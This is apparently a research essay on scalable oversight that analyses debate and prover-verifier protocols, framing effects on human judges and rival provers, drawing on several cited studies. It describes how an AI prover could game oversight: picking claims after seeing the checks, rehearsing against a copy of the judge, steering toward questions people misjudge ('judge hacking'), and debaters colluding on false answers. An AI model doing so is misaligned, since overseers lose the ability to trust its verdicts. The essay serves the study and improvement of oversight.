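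If the players have unlimited computing power, Alice chooses with equal probability among all the top-scoring answers at the game's equilibrium. Pfau and Irving also assume that every bad answer has a good counterpart that scores about as well, such as the same program with the flaw removed. At least half of Alice's answers will then be good. This guarantee is modest if the other half contain sabotage, although the odds improve where bad answers are a small minority. Pfau and Irving say they don't know whether the game still works when the players have limited computing power, as real systems do.

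The research-advice example may have a simpler remedy, which is to show the judge two pieces of advice side by side. If only one mentions the overlooked problem, the judge should prefer that one, and training would then reward systems for mentioning it. This depends on the judge recognising the problem when somebody points it out. The comparison also does little about choices that look harmless one at a time, like the speaker who always gets the best slot.

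Random choice takes power from the prover without giving it to the judge. An organiser who receives a randomly chosen conflict-free schedule no longer has to worry that the model is favouring someone. But if the organiser wanted the keynote to come first and never said so, there is only a one-in-eight chance that it will come first.

### Claims chosen after the checks

Soundness still holds when the prover picks the claim, as long as the verifier makes its random choices afterwards.

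In some proof systems, the verifier or a trusted party makes random choices in advance, which can allow the prover to send its whole proof later in a single message. But a prover who has seen this setup can look for a false claim that the verifier would accept under it.

Suppose a company decides to check the same 40 pages of every 100-page contract, draws the page numbers at random and publishes them. If a contract written before the draw has ten bad pages, the chance that the draw misses all ten is about 1 in 230, so the procedure is fairly sound for such contracts. But a prover who reads the list before writing a contract can put the ten bad pages among the 60 that nobody will check, and the contract will always pass.

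Adaptive soundness, a stronger property, rules this out. *Non-interactive zero-knowledge arguments for QMA, with preprocessing* (2019), a paper on proofs for quantum computations, defines it as security against provers who can choose the statement after the preparatory phase. The contract example shows that a procedure can be sound for fixed statements without being adaptively sound.

Designers can sometimes make it hard for a prover to find *any* false statement together with a proof that the verifier accepts. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, a paper on the foundations of cryptography, needs this property and gets it by making the verifier stricter when the statement is longer. A simplified version of the argument starts from the fact that there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> statements of *n* bits. If each false one has at most a 2<sup>−(*k*+*n*)</sup> chance of having an acceptable proof,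 then the chance that any of them has one is at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, however cleverly the prover searches.

*Multi-theorem (Malicious) Designated-Verifier NIZK for QMA* (2020) instead makes a stronger assumption, that the underlying cryptography resists attackers with far more computing time than security proofs usually allow. Assumptions of this general kind may be getting riskier. Guan and colleagues mention recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, a different and widely used system. They cite these results as a reason to prefer proofs of AI systems' work that need no cryptography.

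Letting debaters pick the questions creates another problem for the prover-estimator guarantee, which is an average over the question distribution *μ*. If A is wrong on some rare type of question, A can pick that type every time, and the theorem doesn't limit how well A does on it.

### A hundred tries at one per cent

A prover that can keep submitting claims gets more chances to pass a false one, even with fresh random choices for every claim. A prover with a particular goal may need only one false claim to pass. If each false claim independently has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

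A much smaller error solves this problem. At the 2<sup>−40</sup> of Guan and colleagues' MNIST test, a prover could submit a million false claims with at most about a one-in-a-million chance that any of them would pass. (This figure doesn't depend on independence, since the chance that at least one claim passes can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.)

A computer can easily reduce the error from 1% to 2<sup>−40</sup>, since this takes only about 33 more rounds of checking if each round halves the error. People can't add rounds as easily. In the scheme that Zhang and colleagues propose, each passed check multiplies a running score, and the organiser accepts the schedule when the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the tolerated chance of accepting a schedule with a conflict. Suppose there are 100 requirements, the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, and *δ*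 is 5%. Each pass multiplies the score by only 1/0.991, so the organiser needs 332 passes. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting any of 100 schedules to 5%, the organiser would need 841 passes for each.

Zhang and colleagues say that their guarantee covers one review of one fixed claim. If the model revises its schedule after a rejection, a new review begins with a new 5% risk. A model that submitted 20 faulty schedules would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. People often ask AI systems to try again, so a guarantee for a single review can give a false sense of security.

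Some attempts may also be hidden from the judge. A prover that has a copy of the judge, or a good enough imitation, can test a thousand claims on it in private and submit one that passes. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk on debate research, describes a similar method in which researchers had a model write several arguments and kept the one that most swayed an artificial judge. A prover that chooses its own claims could select them in the same way. The real judge can defeat this by making fresh random choices, but not where it has a predictable weakness, because its response there isn't random.

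A judge also needs to know what share of the accepted claims are true, and this depends on what the prover submits. Suppose a protocol accepts 90% of true claims and 1% of false ones. If a prover submits 10,000 claims of which only 100 are true, the judge will accept about 90 true claims and 99 false ones. More than half of the accepted claims are then false, even though the protocol works as promised.

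In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one language model (the prover) answered multiple-choice questions, while a weaker one (the verifier) questioned it and then accepted or rejected the answer. With Sonnet 4.6 as prover and Haiku 4.5 as verifier on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the prover's first answer was wrong 47 times and right 151 times. The verifier accepted 7 of the wrong answers and 101 of the right ones unchanged, so about 6% of these accepted answers were wrong. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the same prover's first answer was wrong 417 times. The verifier accepted 134 wrong answers and 24 right ones unchanged, so about 85% of these accepted answers were wrong.

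Part of the difference comes from the verifier, which accepted 32% of wrong answers on the harder test but 15% on the easier one. But if it had judged the GPQA answers as poorly as it judged those from Humanity's Last Exam, only about 29% of the accepted answers would have been wrong. Most of the rise to 85% comes from the larger share of wrong answers that the prover put forward. (The verifier in these simulations ran no prescribed checks, so the figures don't test Zhang and colleagues' theorems.)

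### Debaters who choose their own answer

Most early experiments gave AI systems almost no choice over the claim being judged. In the work Bowman describes, a judge answers a question with two possible answers, and the researchers assign one to each debater. Many of the questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The questions usually have four possible answers, and the researchers cut two. People had therefore written the question and both answers before the debate began.

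An audience member asked Bowman why researchers didn't copy peer review, in which authors defend claims they believe. Bowman replied that he didn't want to assume a model would pick the side the evidence best supports. He added that models debating open-ended questions would probably need more leeway over which version of a claim they defend.

Assigning sides can leave a debater defending a right answer it doesn't believe, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that belief affects persuasiveness. If a model believes the false answer, assigning it that answer could make the falsehood more persuasive than the truth.

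*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a model argues for the answer it prefers. In "open debate", one debater argues for its preferred answer and an opponent argues for the other. In "open consultancy", a single model argues for its preferred answer and a weaker judge questions it. The debater model, Gemini Pro 1.5, preferred the right answer on 88% of questions about a text the judge couldn't see, 84% of questions without such a text and 71% of questions with images.

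In open consultancy, where the judge hears only from a model that has picked its own answer, the judge was about equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. Training on these verdicts would reward wrong answers about as readily as right ones. Compared with open consultancy, the judge in open debate did slightly worse when the model was right but much better when it was wrong. A judge in open consultancy may therefore add almost nothing to the model's own judgement.

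But the model had little freedom in this experiment. The questions came from nine existing datasets, and where a dataset offered several answers, the researchers kept the right one and a random wrong one. For the open versions, they reused debates with assigned sides, selecting those where the assignment happened to match the answer the model gave when asked directly.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model writes its own solution, and a second model, the critic, may agree or disagree with it. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

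Elasky and colleagues tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge and compared debate with a version without a critic. They measured the judge's performance with a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairings where the score rose, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge endorsed fell by 7 to 10 points. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. The researchers caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

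The programming problems come closest to an open request, because many different programs can solve the same problem. But the researchers scored each program only as correct or incorrect. A model that always chose a correct program with a hidden drawback would have scored the same as one that never did. Their study therefore shows that a critic can help a judge reject incorrect answers, but not who benefits when the model chooses among correct ones.

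In all of these experiments, researchers or existing datasets supplied the questions, and no AI system decided what the judge should hear about. This makes sense for measuring accuracy, since researchers need to know the right answers. But high accuracy in these experiments is therefore evidence about closed questions and, at best, about one side of open requests. An experiment on unasked claims would have to plant problems of different importance, let the AI system choose what to report, and count what it left out.

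### When a computer checks the proof

Machine-checked mathematics is a useful test because it nearly removes the question of accuracy. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. For practical purposes, even a persuasive prover cannot get a false formal statement accepted.

Zhang and colleagues warn that checking a formal object doesn't show that it faithfully represents the claim people had in mind. They mention Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a method that turns an informal proof into formal pieces for a proof assistant to check. The proof assistant checks these pieces exactly, but the formal theorem may not match the informal one.

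The twin prime conjecture, an open problem, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Someone might formalise it as the statement that for every number *N*, there are primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *N*, that differ by at most two. This omits the requirement that *p* and *q* be different. A prover can choose the same prime for both, and the statement then follows from the ancient theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The proof assistant will correctly accept the proof, but the twin prime conjecture will still be open.

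Whose failure this is depends on who wrote the formal statement. If a mathematician wrote it, the prover correctly answered a closed question that the mathematician had misstated. If the AI system translated the conjecture itself, the translation was an open request, and rewarding the system for finished proofs favors translations that are easy to prove. Even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone, trying several translations and submitting the one it manages to prove makes a faulty version more likely to reach the judge than a faithful one.

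An AI system that chooses its own theorems has the widest choice of claims. It could prove that 48,271 plus 1 is 48,272, then that 48,272 plus 1 is 48,273, and so on forever, and every result would be correct. A proof assistant doesn't rank theorems by interest, so mathematicians have to decide which ones deserve attention. If there are too many theorems to read, mathematicians may have to rely on the system's own account of which ones matter.

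Mathematics does give the judge an advantage, because a theorem's statement may be one line long when its proof runs to thousands. A person can often read the statement carefully even if nobody can read the proof. In the twin prime example, a mathematician who read that line with some suspicion would probably notice the missing condition. The reader also has to check the definitions that the line relies on, because if the AI system wrote those too, the mistake could be in its definition of "prime".

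## Whether the framing of a claim changes the human verdict

A prover that has to answer someone else's question can still choose how to word its answer. If people accept a claim in one wording and reject it in another with the same meaning, the verdict depends on the wording, and whoever wrote it shares in the decision. Choosing the wording gives the prover little influence over the verdict if people respond the same way to both versions.

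The soundness theorems don't settle which of these happens. They cover every way a prover might word or order its argument, but they treat the person's answers to the small questions as fixed. The human-judgement oracle maps a string of text to an answer. Two wordings of the same question are different strings, so the oracle could return "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and both answers would count as correct. Truth by human standards would then depend on which wording the person saw. In Chen and colleagues' single-prover proofs, whoever wrote the computation chooses the wording, because the computation fixes the questions beforehand, whereas in prover-estimator debate Alice writes the subclaims.

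### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In the first version, one programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 people who read this version, 72% chose the certain option.

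Another 155 people read that under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Saving 200 out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die, but only 22% of this group chose the certain option. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect in the same direction, about half as large as the original.

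The two versions may not have meant the same thing to readers. David Mandel argued in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that most people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. When he wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the effect disappeared. If he is right, the original result comes from an ambiguity, much like the "iceberg" that dishonest debaters exploited in 2019. Whoever words a claim ambiguously can still influence the verdict, but ambiguity is easier to fix than inconsistent preferences.

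The disease problem also differs from an AI debate in that nobody argues for the other side and there is no right answer, since both programmes save 200 people on average.

### Four detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) at Brown University tested whether style sways people when the question has a right answer and the debater has an opponent. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a school's star quarterback disappears. The solution is that his mother locked him in the TV room because she thinks football is too dangerous. Another possible explanation is that he staged the disappearance himself.

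For each story, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, the one readers had suspected most. Each side described the case, argued and then replied, for six turns in all. The researchers produced one plain debate for each story and 64 further versions in which one side argued in a manipulative style. They tried four interventions based on known biases in human judgement: anchoring (giving too much weight to early information), logical fallacies, professional jargon and sheer length. They applied each intervention equally often to both sides, so the manipulative side was right half the time.

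Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after excluding those who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. Each person read one debate, named the suspect they thought was guilty, and got a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

The interventions shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side whose turns contained the manipulation. The first speaker won 67% of the time when its own turns were manipulative and 50% when its opponent's were. The 8.6-point shift is about half that gap because it measures the average change from a debate in which neither side is manipulative.

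| Intervention | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four interventions had a statistically significant effect on its own. The plan allotted only 80 people to each, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The estimates are also too close together to show that any one intervention works better than another. So the study gives fairly good evidence that manipulative style can change verdicts, but little evidence about which style does it.

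The experiment also tested something broader than framing in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, which requires logically equivalent presentations of one argument. The evidence in each story stayed the same, but the longer speeches added a supporting reason and the fallacious ones contained worse reasoning.

### What the 8.6 points leave out

Before people saw the debates, Liu and colleagues tested them on six language models. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way, and otherwise generated a new version. A typical attempt at manipulation would therefore probably have had a smaller effect. But training a prover against its judge also selects for whatever works, over thousands of verdicts instead of six, so the figure could be too low for such a prover.

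A bigger limitation is that the opponent never answered the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's turns and left the other side's unchanged from the plain debate, so nobody pointed out that a long speech added little or that an inference was invalid. The hope behind debate is that an opponent will point out such flaws, so the study can't show how much of the shift would remain after a good reply.

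Some evidence suggests that a reply would help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants were asked to identify that side after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a case may be more willing to call it biased. Only 30% of participants identified the right side.

Speaking order may matter as much as style. Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial order effect. However, they kept the order the same within each story, with the accuser first in two stories and second in the other two, so the same gap could appear if the two stories where the accuser spoke first were easier. If the effect is real, the protocol designer can change verdicts by choosing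 who speaks first.

Either way, these judges were right only about half the time overall, no better than guessing. A judge who can't tell which side has the better case is probably easier to sway than one who can check something decisive. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest were right 46% of the time. In the quarterback story, for example, the mother claims her son left his lunch on the kitchen counter, but his friends have seen it in his locker. Mystery writers tend to hide the solution in details like this, so physical evidence may be less useful outside mystery stories.

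The person in a recursive debate also has an easier job than these judges, who had to weigh two complete cases. Once a dispute about a pull request is narrowed to which library version is installed, jargon and length can do little to sway the person's judgment. That is a good reason to expect smaller framing effects on small factual questions, though the Brown study didn't test any. The reason is weaker for a contract, where even the smallest question may be whether a passage is clear or fair.

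Liu and colleagues told their models to argue manipulatively, so they don't claim that provers would learn to do so unprompted. The training runs by Kenton and colleagues suggest that provers might, at least against a model judge. When Alice's solution was flawed, learning to convince the judge of the right solution seemed much harder for a critic than learning to exploit the judge's blind spots. They caution that people overseeing far more capable systems could fail in different ways.

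### Checking facts and still being misled

Judges might guard against framing by checking claims for themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question online. To guide their research, half of them also got questions from GPT-4 whose answers could help them test its argument.

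The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the system's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. They may have looked mainly for evidence to support the answer because they had already seen it. Presenting a claim as the AI system's answer before the judge has looked into it is also a kind of framing, even without manipulative language.

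Checking a few facts can even make a judge worse. In a simulation with language models in every role, two debaters argued about an invented continent and its rival states, using a page of information that the judge didn't have. The judge could ask a checker whether the page supported particular statements from the debate. The dishonest debater won 1.9% of the time when the judge had no questions, 9.4% with two questions and 5.3% with five. It won none of the 39 debates in which the judge had 20 questions.

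Some of these mistakes came from the checker. For example, the page recorded that one state had paid a penalty, and the judge asked whether it had paid "without dispute". The page didn't mention a dispute, but the checker answered "no", which made an honest debater look wrong. In other cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and concluded that this debater was right. A weaker judge in the same simulation made mostly this second mistake. The judges were models, so people might do better, though people make this mistake too.

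In the pull-request example, the coder might ask the judge to confirm that the library's documentation says what the coder claims. It does, so the judge may trust the coder, even though the production environment runs a different version of the library. Everything the judge checked is true, but the judge has drawn, without noticing, a conclusion about the code that doesn't follow from it.

Formal debate protocols reduce the danger of misleading truths by using a fixed rule, instead of the judge, to decide what is relevant. A true but irrelevant subclaim then doesn't help a dishonest debater, but the judge's role becomes even narrower.

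### Mistakes that a prover can look for

The theory handles human error mainly through robustness, which means that a result still holds when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. This works well if mistakes are scattered. Suppose a procedure asks people about 1,000 passages of a contract and its result can tolerate 100 wrong answers. If people make random mistakes on 3% of the passages, about 30 answers will be wrong, and there is almost no chance of more than 100.

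Now suppose that an AI system drafts the contract in a style that makes people misjudge another 8.6% of the passages. (The figure comes from the Brown study and is only meant to give a sense of scale.) The expected number of wrong answers rises to 116, and the guarantee no longer applies. This happens without anyone lying about an answer, and all the mistakes are in the same direction.

The danger is greater if a debater can choose which question reaches the person. Suppose people misjudge one question in 50, always in the same way. If a verifier picks questions at random, people will misjudge about 2% of them. A debater that can recognise the questions people misjudge, and steer the exchange towards them, could get a wrong judgment every time. A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence that people will judge correctly when a dishonest debater picks the questions.

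In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this kind of exploitation "judge hacking". Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) write in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that this work shows systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They say it also argues that a protocol has to hold up on the worst claims an adversary can reach, not just on average. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments can't test this, because they assigned the statements their debaters defended.

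An honest opponent doesn't automatically fix the problem. The last round of prover-estimator debate compares Bob's estimate with a person's answer. If Bob knows that people misread a certain kind of clause, he scores highest by predicting the misreading and has no reason to correct it. The mistake then counts as the truth for every larger claim that depends on it.

A defender of the judge's authority can still say that the result is true by human standards, but this reply works better when people would make the same mistake however the question was worded. If rewording the question would change their answer, it is hard to see which answer is the human standard, and the prover has decided which one counts by choosing the wording.

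### More judges and more wordings

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, and others have suggested using several judges. If all the judges read the same framing, adding more of them makes the majority verdict more accurate when the framing misleads less than half of people, and less accurate when it misleads more than half. If it misleads 40% of people, a majority of five judges is wrong about 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. If it misleads 60%, those figures rise to about 68% and 98%. Carro and colleagues saw something similar in panels of identical language models, where a shared false belief survived the vote and adding judges didn't help.

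Varying the wording as well as the judge makes more sense. If 101 people all read the same version of the disease problem, a majority will almost certainly choose the sure option under the first wording and reject it under the second. If half read each version, the original figures imply that about 47% will choose it overall, and comparing the two halves will show that the wording is driving the result. The protocol could then count neither majority as an answer.

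This doesn't show which wording is better, and it roughly doubles the number of human answers per question. It also fails if people make the same mistake in both versions. If a designer writes the second wording, the designer gets some of the power that the prover had. If the opponent writes it, the two provers share that power, and each has an incentive to expose what the other's wording hides.

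A protocol could also ask a related question instead of a reworded one. Some of Carro and colleagues' participants read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For instance, one debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the later question was about an accident in 2000. These participants were right 58% of the time, the same as those who answered the debated question. This suggests they learned something about the topic instead of just reacting to the wording. But the samples were small enough that the true difference could be 13 points or more in either direction, and 58% was not clearly better than guessing.

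Discarding uncertain verdicts might help as well. In the same experiments, 61.3% of human verdicts after a debate were right. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold. Filtering by confidence is risky if provers can influence it. Recchia and colleagues' participants grew more confident in wrong answers, and training a prover on confident verdicts would reward it for producing that effect.

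### Measuring the bias

*Can we trust the judge* proposes that debate researchers build human biases into the training of adversarial debaters and model human judgement with signal detection theory. This gives separate measures of how well people can tell true claims from false ones and how readily they say yes, which a simple accuracy score mixes together.

Suppose people who read one wording accept 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, while people who read another accept 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones. By the standard measure in signal detection theory, both groups are equally good at telling true claims from false ones. The first wording only makes people more willing to accept claims. A designer who knows this can correct for it, for example by requiring more "yes" votes when a claim uses the first wording. But if a wording makes true and false claims harder to tell apart,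 changing the threshold for acceptance can't fix that.

Such measurements need claims whose truth the researchers already know, and the results may not carry over to claims whose truth nobody knows. A dishonest prover could also use a good model of human bias to practise misleading people.

Liu and colleagues propose the simpler step of having judges work through the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before deciding. They point to similar checklists for courtroom judges but did not test one in debates. Whoever writes a checklist also tells the judge what matters, and so gets another chance to frame the case.

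### Letting debaters block a question

A more direct remedy is to let debaters block misleading questions, as Irving and his colleagues at UK AISI suggest. This makes some sense because a prover that knows how to exploit a misreading also knows enough to avoid it. An honest debater could use that knowledge to keep the misleading question from reaching the judge.

A dishonest debater could use the same right to block a question that would expose it, so the rules would need to limit how many questions each side can block. Suppose people systematically misjudge 2% of the questions and each debater may block 2%. An honest debater that recognises all the misjudged questions can block them, but a dishonest one can block another 2%, including the questions it most wants to avoid. The computation then has to reach the same result with 4% of the answers missing, which a robust one can do.

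The limit in effect turns a systematic error back into the small fraction of faulty answers that the theory can handle. But it works only if the honest debater can recognise the misreadings, there are few enough of them to block, and the conclusion doesn't depend on any single answer. For example, if one of a contract's 1,000 passages is bad, a dishonest drafter only has to block one question.

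## Whether rival provers end the monopoly on proposals

The case for calling the judge's power a veto assumes that only one party can make proposals. In the one-proposer example, the system earned most when the company merged 90% of its pull requests unread, while the judge's ideal was 50%. Nobody proposed 50%, and the judge accepted the system's proposal of 80% because rejecting it would have meant falling back to 20%. In a debate, a second system can propose what the first left out. If it does so reliably, the judge may not need the power to make proposals.

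### Alaska, Bali and everywhere else

In the holiday debate that Irving and colleagues describe, the judge hears about only two destinations. A judge who saw only Alice's answer, Alaska, couldn't tell whether anywhere else was better. Bob's answer, Bali, gives the judge something to compare it with. By design, neither debater lists the world's other destinations, because a debate that covered them all would be far too long.

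The threat that Bob will name somewhere better is supposed to make Alice open with the best destination. Hawaii can therefore affect the result without anyone mentioning it, if Alice expects that Bob would bring it up.

Bob's threat to name a better place works only if he knows of one, and he only has to beat Alice's answer, not find the best one. Suppose the judge would give Alaska 6 out of 10, Bali 7 and Hawaii 9. If Alice carelessly opens with Alaska, Bob can win with either of the others, and if he has his own reason to send people to Bali, he will say Bali. Neither debater can then switch to Hawaii, because a debater who changes answers loses.

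A 2018 experiment with handwritten digits supports the rule against switching. Irving and colleagues compared a liar who had to commit to one false digit in advance with a liar who didn't. With six pixels revealed, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time against the committed liar and 74.4% against the other. The commitment also made part of the judge's task easier, because the judge had to compare only two digits. Without it, the liar won if the judge chose any of the nine wrong digits. The researchers had made sure that one of the two digits was right, but a traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali has no assurance that either is the right choice.

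The argument also needs a judge who can rank the options consistently. Suppose a traveller prefers Bali to Alaska for the warmth, Hawaii to Bali because it needs no passport, and Alaska to Hawaii because it is quieter. Bob can then beat whichever place Alice names first, so his win doesn't show that he has named the best one. Irving and colleagues would let Alice argue that the places are too different to rank, and Bob would have to respond with a decisive advantage.

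### Two proposers in the merging example

Under the right conditions, a second proposer completely changes the result of the merging example. Suppose the judge's ideal is still 50 and the fallback is 20, while system A earns most at 90 and system B earns most at 10. B replies to A's proposal with one of its own, and the judge picks A's proposal, B's proposal or the fallback, whichever is closest to 50.

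1. If A proposes 80, B replies with 21. That is 29 points from the judge's ideal, while 80 is 30 points away, so the judge takes 21.
2. If A proposes 70, B replies with 31 and wins again. Whenever A goes above 50, B can offer a figure below 50 that is slightly closer to it.
3. The nearer A's proposal is to 50, the less B can drag the result down. If A proposes 50, B can't win with anything else.
4. A therefore proposes 50.

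The judge gets the ideal result without proposing it, and the fallback no longer matters. But this depends on B's preferences, as the following table shows.

| Figure that earns B the most | Result | Distance from the judge's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| No system B | 80 | 30 |
| 90 | 80 | 30 |
| 70 | 70 | 20 |
| 55 | 55 | 5 |
| 50 or less | 50 | 0 |

If B's reward is also highest at 90, B has no reason to propose less than A, and the judge is no better off than before. If B's reward is highest at 70, B will go no lower than 70. The judge is sure of the ideal result only when the two systems don't both benefit from moving it in the same direction.

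Debate training can create this opposition by rewarding each system for winning, whatever figure the judge accepts. B will then undercut A even if it would otherwise have liked 90, so A has to open with 50. This is the best reason to think that debate ends the proposer's monopoly. The method works even for two copies of the same system, as long as both try to win.

If both systems also kept a preference for unread merging from some other part of their training, they might settle on 80 together. Irving and colleagues saw a similar danger when they considered rewarding both debaters for honesty. The game would no longer be zero-sum, and since nobody can define honesty in advance, the debaters could collude on mutually consistent false statements.

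A judge would struggle to spot when both debaters have a reason to leave out a better answer. The 2018 debate rules let them give the same answer. If both say Alaska, competition may have driven them to the best destination, or they may both be omitting a better one, and the transcript could look the same either way.

Careless play also weakens the result. If A mistakenly opens with 80, B wins with 21, and the judge is only one point closer to the ideal than with A alone. Making both systems propose at the same time would help, because neither could then see the other's proposal and barely beat it. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous moves for a different reason, to remove any advantage from speaking first or second.

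### Facts that somebody wants known

Unlike the judge in the merging example, real judges often don't know what every figure would mean and rely on the parties to tell them. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between such parties reveals all the relevant information. They assumed that the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold it but can't lie about it undetected. A perfectly sound protocol would put provers in much the same position.

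They found that a decision-maker may not need competition if that person thinks strategically and knows both which facts matter and what each party wants. Take the feature with a dozen correct versions, one of which ties the company to an expensive supplier. If a coding system leaves out supplier costs, the manager can assume the worst, so the system has to disclose the costs of any version that isn't the worst. This works only if the manager already knows that supplier costs matter.

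When the decision-maker lacks this knowledge or doesn't think strategically, competition isn't generally enough either. But it can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and scepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other cases, the decision-maker needs both competition and scepticism.

This is encouraging for debate, because judges who don't know what to ask need the most help. If the coder hides the supplier's prices and the reviewer is rewarded for defeating the coder, the reviewer has a reason to mention them. But the reviewer has this reason only if the prices can change the verdict. If the judge rules only on whether the code is correct, the prices help neither debater, and both can leave them out.

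In the model in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), the parties can again hide evidence but not fake it. Each may also have no evidence, so silence doesn't prove that anyone is hiding something. If disclosure is costly, an additional party makes the others disclose less. The decision-maker can end up worse off overall, even when the new party's interests are opposed to those of the existing one.

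An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a coder's tests make it 70% likely that some code is good, and a manager who hears nothing from the coder would put it at 60%. Disclosing the tests would raise the manager's estimate by 10 points, just enough to justify the effort of writing them up. Now suppose a reviewer with separate evidence joins. Because the coder believes the 70% figure, the coder expects that evidence to move the manager part of the way towards it, say to 63% on average, even without disclosure. Disclosure would then add only 7 points, so the coder stays silent.

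The effect reverses when hiding evidence, rather than disclosing it, has a downside, for instance because someone may discover the omission and punish it. Each party then discloses more when another joins, and the decision-maker always benefits. If neither hiding nor disclosing has a downside, an extra party doesn't change what the others disclose.

A debate with a strict word limit probably resembles the costly case, since a debater who raises one point has less room for others. The designer could offset this by having the judge penalise omissions the opponent exposes. Irving and colleagues propose that judges punish misleading behaviour when the other debater reveals it, and leaving out a decisive fact could count as misleading.

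### What 507 people judged

The best recent evidence that a rival helps human judges comes from Carro and colleagues. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each of the 507 participants chose between two statements and then read arguments about them. In most conditions, they then chose again between the same two statements.

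In the debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one, in three turns each of at most 100 words. Among people who read a debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a change that chance alone would rarely produce. Among those who got a single adviser arguing for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The comparison between these two groups is less clear than the changes within them. The group that began ten points behind finished about nine points ahead. Judging by the percentages, the groups had about 90 and 80 people, so the gap between the final scores could easily be due to chance. The single adviser was also assigned a side and argued for the false statement in half the sessions, so a judge who knew nothing else could hardly expect to learn much from the advice.

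Groups did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident answers, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. They calculated both results by regrouping answers they had already collected, not by running separate experiments. Discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

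The same debates helped AI judges less than they helped people. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Most of these models started with high scores, probably because the facts were in their training data, so a debate could give them less new information than it gave people.

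The participants saw both statements before anyone argued, so the single adviser had a monopoly on argument but not on options. Debate improved people's choice between two options that the researchers had supplied, and the study can't show whether a rival would have added a better one. The researchers also didn't have experts check the statements. If both statements in a pair had been slightly wrong, neither debater could have proposed a third, because each had to defend the one it was given.

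### A critic that checks without proposing

The May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues gave the first system more freedom because it wrote its own program or puzzle solution, but the critic didn't offer a rival one. The following table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score in each pairing. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself in cases where its verdict was right.

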